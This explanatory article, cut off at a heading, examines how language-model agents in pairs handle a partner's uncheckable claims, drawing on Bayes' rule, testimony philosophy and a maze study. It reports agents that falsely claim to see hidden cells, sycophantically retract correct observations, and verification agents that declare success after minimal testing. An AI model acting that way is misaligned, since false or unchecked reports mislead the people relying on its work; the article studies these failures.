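# When language-model agents accept a partner's claims they cannot check

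## When an agent must take its partner's word

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses what to do next. The model only generates text, continuing from everything in its context window (its instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far). Software around the model turns parts of that text into actions, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and adds the results to the context window for the next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop."

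Developers often set several agents to work on one task, and those agents rarely have the same information. One agent has read a file or seen an image, and another must act on the first agent's report, often with no way to verify it. Sometimes the second agent accepts the report even though it conflicts with what that agent can see, and takes back its own earlier statement. Accepting the report can be sensible, since the partner may well have seen something that the agent has not, but it can also mean discarding the only correct observation in the conversation.

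Here, words like "know," "believe" and "trust" describe what an agent writes and what it does next, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a human belief.

### How two agents hold a conversation

Chat models are designed to talk with one person. Most accept three types of message: a system message with general instructions, user messages from the person, and assistant messages, which are the model's own replies. None of these types is meant for another agent's messages, so a developer who connects two agents has to pass each agent's output to the other under one of the existing labels. Usually each agent has its own version of the dialogue, in which its own messages are labeled as the assistant's and its partner's as the user's.

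*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that solve mazes in pairs, weighs three ways to give an agent its partner's messages. The simplest is to relay them as if a user had written them, but developers train models to behave in particular ways toward users, which makes some models too agreeable. Another is to paste the whole dialogue into a single user message, like a script. That probably weakens the tendency to agree, but the format is unfamiliar to models trained on back-and-forth messages. The researchers chose a compromise in which a system message explains that the user will only carry messages to and from another agent, and a prefix on each relayed message marks it as coming from that agent. The partner's words still arrive as user messages, so an agent may yield to its partner partly because of how it has learned to treat users.

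The two agents exchange only these messages, and neither can see the other's context window. However, an agent's own evidence does not fade as a person's memory would. In the maze study, the agent's input at every turn includes its map and the full dialogue, so it can check both before it answers.

### Why their information differs

Agents from two organizations start out with different facts, partly because organizations keep data private and give their agents different tools and permissions. In Davidson and colleagues' programming example, a code base may be too big for one agent's context window, or each agent may have permission to open only some of the files.

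Other differences are deliberate. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing a task among agents to protect context, work in parallel or specialize. Protecting context means keeping irrelevant material out of an agent's input, because its answers can get worse as the input grows. In the guide's example, a customer-support agent must diagnose a technical fault and also needs details of the customer's order. If it looked up the order, it would add more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history to its input. Instead, a second agent reads the record and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The support agent can then concentrate on the fault, but if the summary contains a mistake, the agent has nothing to check it against. The guide also warns of a "telephone game," in which information degrades each time one agent passes it to the next.

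Researchers also split information on purpose so that they can study communication under controlled conditions. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a Lego task in which three "directors" each see one side of a target structure. A fourth participant, the "builder," sees none of these views but is the only one who can place blocks. The researchers call this collaborative epistemic asymmetry, a situation in which participants must pool what they know to solve a shared problem and none of them starts with the solution. Jigsaw exercises in classrooms and difficult medical diagnoses work the same way.

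### A maze in two halves

The system diagram in Davidson and colleagues' study shows a maze small enough to solve by eye, together with the two copies that the agents receive.

```
    Full maze        Agent A's copy     Agent B's copy

    1 2 3 4            1 2 3 4            1 2 3 4
1   @ . . .        1   @ . ? ?        1   @ ? . .
2   . # . #        2   ? ? . #        2   . # ? ?
3   . . . #        3   . . ? ?        3   ? ? . #
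4   # # . *        4   # ? . *        4   ? # ? *
```

The @ marks the start and the * marks the goal. A dot is an open cell, # is a wall, and a question mark covers a cell that the holder of that copy cannot see. The agents move one cell at a time, never diagonally, and only when both agree on the move. A step into a wall ends the game. Each agent gets the rules and its own copy, without row or column numbers, so the two must work out for themselves how to refer to a cell. (The main experiments used 6 by 6 mazes.)

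The cell at row 1, column 2, written (1,2), is open on A's copy and covered on B's. It is a private observation of A's, meaning information that one agent has and its partner lacks. Each agent has seven private observations in this maze, and only the start and the goal appear on both copies. Both routes to the goal, one along the top and one down the left side, cross some cells that only A can see and some that only B can see, so neither agent can plan a whole route from its own copy.

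VanderHoeven and colleagues treat private information as the set of possibilities that an agent cannot rule out. In the maze, seven cells are covered on A's copy, and each could be open or a wall, so 2⁷ = 128 mazes fit what A sees (somewhat fewer if A discards mazes with no route to the goal). Each time A accepts a report from B about a covered cell, it halves the number of mazes that remain, and seven true reports leave one. But if A accepts a false report, it discards the real maze, and later true reports will not bring it back unless A reconsiders the report it accepted.

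### Four kinds of claim

Suppose B reports that (1,3) is open. A's copy has a question mark there, and A can see no evidence either way. B's report is an uncheckable claim, meaning one that an agent cannot test against anything it can observe when it must decide.

An agent can sometimes check a claim about a cell that its own copy of the maze marks with a question mark. For example, A tells B that (4,3) is open. B cannot see that cell, but it can see a wall at (3,4), directly above the goal. The goal is in a corner, so its only other neighbor is (4,3). If the maze has a solution, (4,3) must be open, and B can confirm A's report by reasoning from its own copy.

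Suppose B reports that (4,3) is a wall. A can check this against its own map, where (4,3) is open, but it cannot see why the two agents disagree. One of them may have misread its copy. Or both may have read correctly but be using the same label for different cells, which is called a coordinate mismatch. If B writes the column first, its "(4,3)" means column 4, row 3, where B's copy does have a wall. Comparing the start and goal would not expose the mismatch, because (1,1) and (4,4) are the same in either order. Other comparisons could even hide it. B would report its wall in row 4, column 2 as "(2,4)." A would read that as row 2, column 4, where its own copy happens to have a wall, and wrongly treat the report as confirmed. If A then accepts B's claim about (4,3), it rules out the only entrance to the goal, although neither agent has misread its own map.

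A claim can also contradict something the listener said earlier. For example, A writes that (3,2) is open, and two turns later B replies that A had described it as a wall. A can check the transcript to see what it wrote and the map to see whether it was right. If A apologizes and retracts without consulting either, it has accepted a claim it could have checked. Retracting is not a fault in itself, because agents do misread their maps. But if A's earlier statement was only a guess about a covered cell, such as that (2,2) was open, A has no observation to check B's correction against. The correction is then as uncheckable as any other report about a cell A cannot see.

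Finally, an agent can test some claims later by acting on them. B's report about (1,3) is also one of these, since A could in principle step onto the cell and find out. Whether that helps depends on the consequences of the test. In the maze, stepping into a wall ends the game, so A would learn the answer too late to use it, and the claim is in practice uncheckable. If hitting a wall only used up a turn, the same claim would be checkable but not yet checked. Software work often allows this kind of check. An agent told that "all tests pass" can usually run the tests, and Anthropic suggests giving that job to a dedicated verification agent. It also notes in its guide that such agents tend to run one or two tests and then declare success, so a claim can stay unchecked even when checking it is an agent's only job.

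### Understanding a message and believing it

A coordinate mismatch is a failure of understanding, so trusting the partner more or less would not fix it. The psychologists Clark and Brennan gave the standard account of how people prevent such failures in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). In grounding, speakers establish that they understand a message in the same way, well enough for their current purpose. One person first presents an utterance, and the other then "accepts" it by giving evidence of having understood it. B can accept A's report in this sense and still think it is wrong.

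Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding, not just a lack of objections. In one of their examples, a caller reads out a book's identification number and the listener repeats it. An agent that answered "row 4, column 3, a wall?" would reveal the mismatch in the maze at once, whereas answering "OK" would leave it hidden.

This happens to people too. In the HCRC MapTask, a collection of human dialogues from 1991, one person guides another along a route while the two look at slightly different maps. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) describes a case in which both people talk about "the parked van" but mean different vans, because the guide's map has two and the follower's has one. In the annotated dialogues the paper used, the two people did not share an interpretation for 27.9% of 13,077 such expressions, either because they had misunderstood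 each other or had not yet settled what the expression meant.

Once a listener has understood a claim, it still has to decide whether to believe it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) introduced its title term for the mental mechanisms that protect people from misinformation. For an agent, epistemic vigilance means weighing what others say against its own evidence and their reliability, and raising conflicts when they appear. Sperber and colleagues insist that vigilance is compatible with trust and is the opposite only of blind trust. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still pay them some attention. Vigilance can concern the source (is this speaker competent and honest?) or the content (does this fit what I already have reason to believe?). In the maze both agents want to reach the goal, so they have little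 reason to doubt each other's honesty, and vigilance mostly means catching errors.

Sperber and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a report contradicts the listener's own belief. If the source seems unreliable, the listener can dismiss the report. If the source is authoritative and the listener's belief was weak, the listener can correct the belief, as when a man you took for 22 tells you that he is 29. If the listener is confident in both the belief and the source, the listener must either revise the belief or trust the source less, and it is not obvious which. An agent faces this third situation when a partner that has been right so far contradicts its map.

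Deference means adopting a partner's claim because the partner made it, and the term implies no criticism. A defers reasonably when it accepts B's report that (1,3) is open, because B can see the cell and A cannot. Unwarranted acceptance is deference that the agent's total evidence does not support, including its own map, the dialogue, the rules and whatever it has learned about the partner. The outcome does not determine whether acceptance was warranted, because a well-supported report can turn out false and an agent that ignores its own map can get lucky. The ideal is calibrated reliance, which means relying on, checking or overruling a partner as its reliability and the consequences of error warrant. In a game that ends at the first wrong step, asking B to reread a cell takes one message and is usually worth it.

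Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to at the expense of accuracy, so a single retraction does not establish it. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) study sycophancy about facts. They count a model as sycophantic only when its stated support for a claim follows the user's attitude beyond what any new evidence from the user accounts for. In their example, a patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic. *MT-PingEval* (2026), a set of games for pairs of models with private information, uses a looser definition that includes any uncritical agreement between the players. The two definitions can classify the same reply differently, and it is disputed whether deferring to a partner that has seen something the listener has not should be called sycophancy.

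### Instructions, arguments and majorities

Obeying an instruction differs from deferring to a claim. Sperber and colleagues point out that speakers ask to be believed when they assert something and ask for compliance when they make a request. If B writes "move right," A can comply without forming any view about the maze. In practice, instructions often contain claims, as in "move right, it's clear." Botas and colleagues found that all 18 models they tested were more willing to go along with a doubtful claim when it was part of a task than when the user simply discussed it.

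An agent can also be persuaded by an argument, which doesn't always require trusting its partner. Suppose A tells B that (4,3) must be open, because B's own copy has a wall above the goal and the goal has only one other neighbor. B can check each step on its own map and reach the conclusion without trusting A. Many arguments, though, rest partly on claims B can't check. If A argues for a route through (1,2) and (2,3), B can check the logic but must take A's word for the premises, which are A's private observations.

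Following a majority means giving weight to how many others agree, which can be good evidence if the others looked independently. If two partners both report a wall and one of them is only repeating the other, the second report adds almost nothing. The psychologist Solomon Asch made the pressure to agree with a majority famous with experiments in which confederates gave plainly wrong answers. Sperber and colleagues cite a version with three-year-olds, most of whom stuck with what they saw. In a dialogue between two agents, neither agent is outnumbered, so when one gives way, it cannot be because more others disagree with it.

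## How much weight an uncheckable report deserves

How much a partner's report should change the listener's mind depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and how often the partner is wrong about such things. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

### A report about a hidden cell

Suppose A's copy of the maze has a question mark at (1,3), and B reports that the cell is open. Call this report r. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the cell is open, now that A has received r:

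```
P(open | r) = P(r | open) × P(open) / P(r)
```

P means "the probability of," and the vertical bar means "given." P(open) is the prior, the probability A should give to "open" before B reports anything. P(r | open) is the chance that B would send this report if the cell really were open, and P(r) is the chance that B would send it at all. The same equation holds with "wall" in place of "open." Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(r), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

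```
P(open | r)     P(open)     P(r | open)
-----------  =  -------  ×  -----------
P(wall | r)     P(wall)     P(r | wall)
```

The first term is the odds after the report, and the second is the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the weight the report deserves. It measures how many times more likely B is to call an open cell open than to call a wall open.

The numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose walls fill 30% of cells, and B is wrong 10% of the time about both walls and open cells. If B reports that a cell is open, the prior odds of 7 to 3 are multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, giving 21 to 1. The chance that the cell is open rises from 70% to about 95%, so A should mostly believe B's report even though A cannot check it.

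If B had reported a wall, the ratio would still be 9, but the prior odds of a wall are only 3 to 7, so A should be about 79% sure of the wall. The same partner deserves less belief when it reports something less common. If B were wrong half the time, the ratio would be 1 and its reports should not change A's beliefs at all.

### When the partner contradicts the map

Suppose that, in a version of the maze, both agents can see a certain cell and each independently misreads 5% of cells. A reads the cell as open. That reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so it raises the odds of "open" from 7:3 to about 44:1, a probability of about 98%. Then B reports a wall. Because B is as reliable as A, its report divides the odds by 19 and returns them to 7:3.

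The two reports cancel, so A is back at the 30% prior for a wall. A should be much less sure than it was, but "open" is still more likely, and A has no grounds for saying it misread its map. With these numbers, a wall would be the likelier answer only if B's error rate were below about 2.2%, less than half of A's, because B's report has to outweigh both A's reading and the prior.

### One label, two cells

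So far both agents have meant the same cell. But if one writes the row first and the other writes the column first, their reports can conflict even if neither agent misreads anything. Two models used these different orders in a real maze dialogue.

If the agents mean the same cell, their reports conflict only when exactly one of them misreads it, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. If they mean different cells, each agent reports a wall with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32%. Assuming that knowing one cell tells you nothing about the other, the chance that only one agent reports a wall is 2 × 0.32 × 0.68, or about 43.5%. A conflict is therefore about 4.6 times as likely with a coordinate mismatch as without one. If A initially put the probability of a mismatch at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), one conflict raises it to about one third. A second conflict, over another pair of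 cells, would raise it to 70%.

Agreement is much weaker evidence. Mismatched reports agree 56% of the time, mostly because most cells are open. One agreement therefore lowers a suspected 10% chance of a mismatch only to about 6.5%.

The possibility of a mismatch also changes what A should believe about its own cell. If B is describing some other cell, B's report doesn't count against A's reading, and A should stay 98% sure that its cell is open. Averaging over the two possibilities, A should be about 79% sure, compared with 70% if it had ruled out a mismatch.

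The case for suspicion is even stronger in the half-hidden maze. Apart from the start and the goal, B cannot see any cell that A can see. If B makes a firm report about one of those cells, B must be guessing, mistaken, repeating something from the dialogue, or using different coordinates. A can only reason this way if it knows that the copies don't overlap.

### What mistakes cost and what a question is worth

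A's decision should depend on the consequences of each error as well as its probability. If A wrongly accepts "open," it may step into a wall and end the game. If it wrongly accepts "wall," the agents usually just take a longer route. But when the cell is the only way to the goal, a false "wall" makes a solvable maze look impossible. A false "wall" is also harder to discover, because the agents avoid the cell.

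Suppose, as a rough example, that A loses 100 points for stepping into a wall and 10 for taking a detour. Stepping is then worthwhile only if the chance of a wall is below 10%. B's report about the hidden cell leaves a chance of about 4.5%, so A should act on it. (If hitting a wall meant losing 1,000 points, the same report would not be good enough.) After the conflict, the chance of a wall is about 21%, so A should take the detour even though the cell is probably open. A can do so without saying that B was right. A reader can't tell from a transcript that records only the move whether A took a precaution or changed its mind.

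A can also ask. The standard way to price a question is its expected value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write this in a form that an agent can compute:

```
VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(after y) − V(now)
```

Here q is the question and y is a possible answer, with probability p(y). V is the expected result of the best action available, judged now or after hearing y, and Σ sums over all possible answers. The agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than what it loses by asking.

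In the conflict over the cell, suppose A could settle the matter by asking B whether it writes the row or the column first. There is about a one-third chance that B's answer reveals a mismatch, in which case A can step onto the cell with an expected loss of only 2.2 points. Otherwise A takes the detour and loses 10 points.

| A's response to the conflict | Expected loss in points |
|---|---|
| Insist, and step onto the cell | 20.6 |
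| Yield, and take the detour | 10.0 |
| Ask how B numbers cells, then choose | 7.4, plus the cost of the message |

So the question is worth about 2.6 points, and if the penalty for sending a message is smaller than that, asking is better than yielding or insisting. The question's value is higher than the table shows, because B's answer would also help A interpret every other report B has sent. For the same reason, the question is worth more early in the game. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) makes the general point that a question's value should depend on when the agent asks it, and traces the value of information to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

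Asking B to look again can also help. In the hidden-cell case, a second reading is worth about 2.7 points, provided that B rereads its map and that a mistake the first time doesn't make the same mistake more likely the second time. The question is worth nothing if B just repeats its earlier answer, or if the answer can't change what A does. For example, if the detour lost A 1 point instead of 10, A would take it however B numbered the cells.

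Dong and colleagues tested their rule on agents that question users in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The agent estimated its own probabilities, simulated possible answers, and asked its best question only if the expected benefit exceeded the penalty for asking. A common alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, but that threshold doesn't vary with the stakes, and developers have to tune it for each task. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same test to decide when to ask. In one of its tasks, messages carry no penalty up to a word limit, after which the penalty rises steadily.

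### Reports that come with a probability

All of these calculations assume that B's error rate is known. B could help by stating how sure it is, since "open" alone doesn't show whether B was certain or nearly undecided.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show how much information can be lost when agents report only their conclusions. In their simplest model, two agents must choose between two actions, and each sees only some of the evidence. In one case, Alice's first piece of evidence makes action 1 look 70% likely to be right. Bob's evidence lowers that to 55%, and Alice's other piece, which she can interpret only in light of Bob's, would lower it to 45%. If they exchange probabilities, they correctly prefer the other action. If they exchange only their preferred actions, Alice says "1," Bob also says "1" because 55% still favors it, and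 Alice learns nothing from his reply. The pair then gets the wrong answer, even though both agents reason perfectly and Bob is right to agree with Alice. With the paper's weights, this happens in a quarter of cases.

A stated probability is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that it matches how often the agent is right. Of all the occasions when B reports 70%, the claim should be true about 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues model two ways in which a report can go wrong:

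```
reported = 1/2 + c × (p − 1/2) + λ × (q − 1/2)
```

Here p is the probability B should report, given its own evidence and what A has told it, and q is the probability A has just reported. B is overconfident when c is above 1. The researchers represent sycophancy with a positive λ (lambda), which pulls B's report toward A's.

Suppose A reports an 80% chance that a cell is open. B has no evidence about the cell, so it should also report 80%. With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, B instead reports 95%. If A takes that at face value, it will wrongly conclude that B has seen something new, when B has only exaggerated A's own report.

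Within this model, Shi and colleagues proved that a correction trained on past pairs of reports can recover the probability B should have given. In their maze tests with language models, probabilities stated in words were often no more useful than naming a single move, but correcting them for bias consistently improved the results.

### Whether to trust a stranger

Philosophers disagree about what a listener should assume about a partner that has no track record and states no probabilities. They treat this as a problem of testimony, their term for learning from what others say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, traces the two main positions to Thomas Reid and David Hume. Reid's followers hold that we may believe people unless we have a reason not to. Hume's followers hold that we need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and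 that those reasons must come from perception, memory and inference. This second view is called reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to other kinds of evidence.

Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) is an influential modern defense of default trust. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person may accept a statement that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources, other things being equal, tend to be sources of truth. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives the example of a stranger who tells you that she grew up in Spokane. On Burge's view, you may believe her even though you know nothing about her. If she turned out to be lying, you would still have been entitled to believe her, provided that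 you had no sign of the lie.

The main objection to this policy is that it permits gullibility. In the encyclopedia entry's example, you find a notebook that aliens have dropped and read in it, in what looks like English, that tigers ate some of their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt this, but believing it seems irrational. Graham accepts the principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason, since the reliability of what people say may depend on contingent facts about human social life.

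Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues for the other side. According to commonsense psychology, lies and honest mistakes are both quite common on some subjects, so someone's assertion alone is not enough reason to believe it. A hearer should always assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent on the matter at hand. Fricker asks hearers only to stay alert for warning signs, not to carry out a security check. If they notice none, they may assume that the speaker is sincere, and also competent on matters that people nearly always get right, such as what they had for breakfast or what familiar object is in front of them. On harder subjects, they need specific knowledge of the speaker to assume competence.

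Critics reply that Fricker's standard is too strict. Young children have too little experience to assess their parents, and a traveler who asks a passerby for directions knows almost nothing about that person, yet both seem justified in believing what they hear. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) uses research on how people detect deception to argue that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. This objection matters less in the maze, where the danger is error rather than lying.

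The two sides disagree less when a partner contradicts something the listener can see. For Burge, stronger reasons override the entitlement to believe a speaker, and Fricker expects a rational hearer to weigh the testimony against the other evidence. She also warns against lowering one's estimate of a speaker's trustworthiness just because the claim is surprising. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the prior odds already reflect the surprise, so reducing the likelihood ratio too would count it twice.

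The dispute therefore matters most for hidden cells and unfamiliar partners, and neither default carries over easily to language models. Fricker's presumption of competence depends on common knowledge about human perception, and no such knowledge exists about a model reading a grid of symbols. If Graham is right that default trust depends on facts about human society, that default also needs new support when the speaker is a program. It is safer to measure the speaker's error rate. Fricker allows for this, since a hearer can build a track record for a speaker by independently confirming some of its claims. Researchers have tested whether models adjust their trust to such a record.

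### Acceptance as a decision

Chu-Carroll and Carberry's *Generating Information-Sharing Subdialogues in Expert-User Consultation* (1995) describes a dialogue system that advises students about courses and treats accepting a claim as an explicit step. When a student proposes a belief, the program gathers the evidence for and against it, including the student's own statement. That statement counts for more if the student knows the subject well and speaks firmly. *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation*, by the same authors and from the same year, gives the rule for deciding. If the evidence on one side strongly outweighs the other, the program adopts or rejects the belief. If the difference is below a preset threshold, the program starts an "information-sharing subdialogue," a short exchange in which it and the student explain what they know before it decides again.

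A hearer needs more than a lack of contrary evidence to accept a claim. In one of Chu-Carroll and Carberry's examples, a student tells an adviser that next semester's AI course has been canceled, without saying how they know. The adviser has no evidence against this, but students are not usually experts on the timetable, so she should ask before believing it. On this point, Chu-Carroll and Carberry are closer to Fricker than to Burge.

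The program also avoids unnecessary questions. When it is unsure about some of the student's reasons, it evaluates the claim twice, once assuming the doubtful reasons are all true and once assuming they are all false. If the verdict is the same both times, it decides without asking. Otherwise it looks for the smallest set of doubtful reasons that would decide the claim. For example, a student says that Logic is a better choice than Algorithms because Dr. Smith is teaching it. The program has a strong belief that Smith will be on sabbatical, so it asks, "Isn't Dr. Smith going on sabbatical next year?"

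Chu-Carroll and Carberry describe four ways to open such an exchange. The right one depends on what the agent already knows, and all four are easy to adapt to the maze:

| What the agent knows | What it should do | A version for the maze |
|---|---|---|
| It has evidence against the claim, and would accept the claim if that evidence proved wrong | Present the evidence and invite the partner to challenge it | "Isn't (4,3) open? My copy shows a dot there." |
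| It has no evidence against the claim and doesn't know the partner's reasons | Ask for the reasons | "How do you know that (1,3) is open?" |
| It has less decisive evidence against the claim and doesn't know the partner's reasons | Ask for the reasons and present its own evidence | "Why do you think the top route is blocked? I can see an open cell on it." |
| It knows the partner's reasons and has less decisive evidence against the claim | Say that it is unsure, and why | "I'm not sure the top route is blocked, because I can see an open cell on it." |

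Each of these either adds the agent's own evidence to the dialogue or draws out the partner's. An apology followed by a retraction does neither. When the agent has enough evidence to reject a claim, it must tell its partner that it disagrees and why, but only if the disagreement affects the plan. If both sides agree on the conclusion, they can leave differences in their reasons unresolved.

People often accept a claim without saying so. Walker (1992), in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, studied calls to a radio show about personal finance and found that speakers often had to infer acceptance from whatever the other person said next. A listener could also show that she understood a suggestion and reject it seconds later. The host told a caller named Ruth that he would like $15,000 in a two-and-a-half-year certificate. She repeated the amount and the term as a question, and when he confirmed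 them, she rejected the suggestion, saying, "Gee. Not at my age."

Walker's explanation is that cooperative speakers follow a rule: "Conversants must provide evidence of a detected discrepancy in belief as soon as possible." If everyone follows it, a speaker who hears no objection can assume acceptance, but only as a default that later evidence can overturn. In *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* (1996), Walker argues that even a listener who says "uh huh" asserts only that they have understood, and merely suggests that they agree. A reply can also reject a claim without contradicting it. If one person says there is a man in the garage and the other answers, "There's something in the garage," the second speaker is casting doubt on whether it is a man.

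Callers to a radio show can use tone of voice to show whether they accept or question a statement. In Walker's recordings, most repetitions immediately after the other person's statement signaled acceptance, and the exceptions ended on a rising, questioning tone. Agents that exchange text have only words and punctuation. If A answers "OK" to a report that conflicts with A's map, B has good reason to treat the matter as settled.

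Walker also points out that a late objection takes more work to resolve, because the speakers have already drawn further conclusions from the disputed belief and must revise those too. If A waits ten turns to mention that its map shows (4,3) open, the agents have to reconsider every route they ruled out because of the supposed wall.

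## Maze dialogues in which agents accept a partner's map

Davidson and colleagues designed their maze game to test whether models that can solve a problem alone can also solve it with a partner. They first released the study in November 2025 and presented the current version at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026. In some of the game's dialogues, an agent gives up a correct observation because its partner's report seems to contradict it.

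### How the study works

The main experiments used mazes of 6 by 6 cells, with walls in about 30% of the cells and an average solution of seven to nine steps. Each of 32 models first tried to solve mazes alone in two versions, one with the complete map and one with two half-hidden copies that it had to combine. The model then played with another instance of itself, each with one of the copies. A drop in performance between the two solo versions reflects the difficulty of combining the maps, and a further drop in the paired game reflects the difficulty of doing so through conversation.

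The researchers collected 100 solutions from each model in each solo version, and 100 dialogues in the paired version. They also paired some models with different ones, for at least 50 dialogues per pairing. A dialogue ended after 50 turns, or earlier if an agent wrote a set phrase announcing that the pair had reached the goal. The agents could describe the maze in any format. The researchers also told them that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged them from checking each other's reports.

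The agents described their moves in too many ways for a simple program to read the route from a transcript, so another model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, served as the grader and extracted the moves both agents had agreed on. Software then tested the route against the real maze under many coordinate systems and kept the most favorable result. When two other models graded a sample of the paired dialogues, their verdicts mostly matched gpt-4.1's.

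The score gives partial credit:

```
score = (a − b) / a
```

Here a is the length of the shortest route from the start to the goal, and b is the distance left to the goal from the pair's last valid position. If the shortest route has eight steps and the pair hits a wall with two steps to go, the pair scores 0.75. A pair that hits a wall on its first move scores 0, and one that ends up farther from the goal than it started scores less than 0.

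The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs. A model working alone is told to plan carefully and can review its solution before submitting it. Pairs aren't given that advice, and they can't take back a bad move once they agree on it.

### Two agents agree to walk into a wall

One of the published dialogues is between two instances of grok-3, a model from the company xAI. The start is at row 1, column 1, and the goal is at row 5, column 5. Only two cells matter for the first move:

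| Cell | Agent 1's copy | Agent 2's copy | Actual maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start (row 1, column 2) | Open | Hidden | Open |
| Below the start (row 2, column 1) | Hidden | Wall | Wall |

The pair should move right. Agent 1 can see that this is safe, and Agent 2 can see that moving down would end the game.

Agent 1 first lists the cells on its map, giving each cell's row before its column without saying so. It correctly reports that (1,2), the cell to the right of the start, is open. It also reports that (2,1), the cell below the start, is open, although its map has a question mark there. It then suggests moving right to (1,2).

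Agent 2 answers with its own list, but writes the column first. The wall below the start is in column 1, row 2, so Agent 2 lists it as "(1,2)." It concludes that Agent 1 has proposed stepping into this wall, and suggests moving down to (2,1) instead. When it looks up (2,1) on its own map, column first, it finds the hidden cell to the right of the start, so it writes, "I'll trust your information."

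This message is inconsistent because, if the column comes first, (2,1) is to the right of the start, not below it. Agent 2 has copied Agent 1's directions ("right to (1,2)," "down to (2,1)") while reading the coordinates on its own map in the opposite order. It could have caught the mistake without coordinates, because its copy of the map has a wall directly under the start symbol.

Agent 1 then agrees that (1,2) is a wall "even though it appears as a path on mine," because a wall on either map is enough to rule out a cell, and apologizes for suggesting it. It also endorses the move down, saying that (2,1) is clear on its own map and that Agent 2 has confirmed this. Both statements are false, since the cell is hidden on Agent 1's map and Agent 2 had written that it was hidden on its own map too.

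Both agents now favor moving down, which takes them into the wall and ends the game on the first move. The grading could miss the collision if the grader recorded the move as "(2,1)" instead of "down," because the software could then read the column first and place the pair on the open cell.

### Mismatch, false report and deference

Three things went wrong in this exchange, and they need different remedies. The agents used the same labels for different cells, Agent 1 reported a cell it could not see, and each agent accepted something from the other without asking about it.

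The coordinate mismatch might have been harmless without the false report. If Agent 1 had correctly listed (2,1) as hidden, Agent 2 would have found that (2,1) was also hidden under its own numbering. The two copies together show the whole maze, so this would have been a sign that the agents meant different cells.

The false report might also have been harmless without the mismatch. If both agents had written the row first, Agent 2 would have replied that (2,1) was a wall and that it couldn't see (1,2). Agent 1 could then have rechecked its map, found a question mark at (2,1), and accepted the correction, which would have given the pair good reason to move right.

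The agents' deference allowed the two errors to combine, but Agent 1's deference was worse because it gave up something it could verify by rereading its own map. Agent 2 believed it couldn't see a cell, so it accepted the report of a partner that claimed to see it. That is a sensible policy, and it failed here because Agent 2 had looked up the wrong cell. Trusting Agent 1 less would not have fixed that mistake.

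Avoiding the disputed cell did not make Agent 1's route safer. Its rule, that a wall on either map rules out a cell, works well when the other map has a question mark. But the detour led through a cell that Agent 1 couldn't see, and Agent 2 had written that it couldn't see it either. Agent 1 gave up a cell it had observed for one supported only by its own false report. It then treated Agent 2's acceptance of that report as confirmation, although that acceptance added no new evidence.

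The conflict should have made Agent 1 suspicious. When two copies overlap only at the start and the goal, as in the maze shown earlier, any conflict over another cell must come from misreading, misreporting or mismatched labels. Agent 1 could not be sure that the copies overlapped only there, because the instructions state only that each map hides some coordinates.

Agent 1 had other evidence, however. Agent 2 listed walls at (1,2), (3,5), (4,1) and (6,2), and Agent 1 had just listed the first three as open. Three conflicts in one message are unlikely to all be slips. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, they would raise an initial 10% probability of a coordinate mismatch to about 91%. Agent 1 could have asked, "Is your wall at (1,2) to the right of the start or below it?"

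Swapping the coordinates would still have left the maps in conflict. Read with the column first, Agent 2's coordinates put walls at row 2, column 1; row 5, column 3; row 1, column 4; and row 2, column 6. Agent 1 had also listed three of those cells as open. If Agent 2 read its copy correctly, Agent 1 must have reported at least three cells that it couldn't see or had misread. So after settling the coordinates, the agents would still have had to compare their maps cell by cell.

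*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes a similar failure in a newer model, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5. Two instances of it had to cross a street map of 7 by 7 cells. Only Agent 2 could see walls, so Agent 1 relied on it to report them. Agent 2 listed eight walls but swapped the row and column, which put six of them in the wrong place. The other two, at (1,1) and (3,3), read the same either way. Agent 1 noticed a problem with the coordinates and corrected them in its next message, but it never questioned the list of walls, and the agents planned their route around walls that did not exist.

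Here the agents did discuss their coordinates, but that wasn't enough. Once Agent 1 had reason to think its partner was using the wrong convention, every earlier report that used that convention was in doubt, and Agent 1 needed to ask for the list again.

### When giving way is justified

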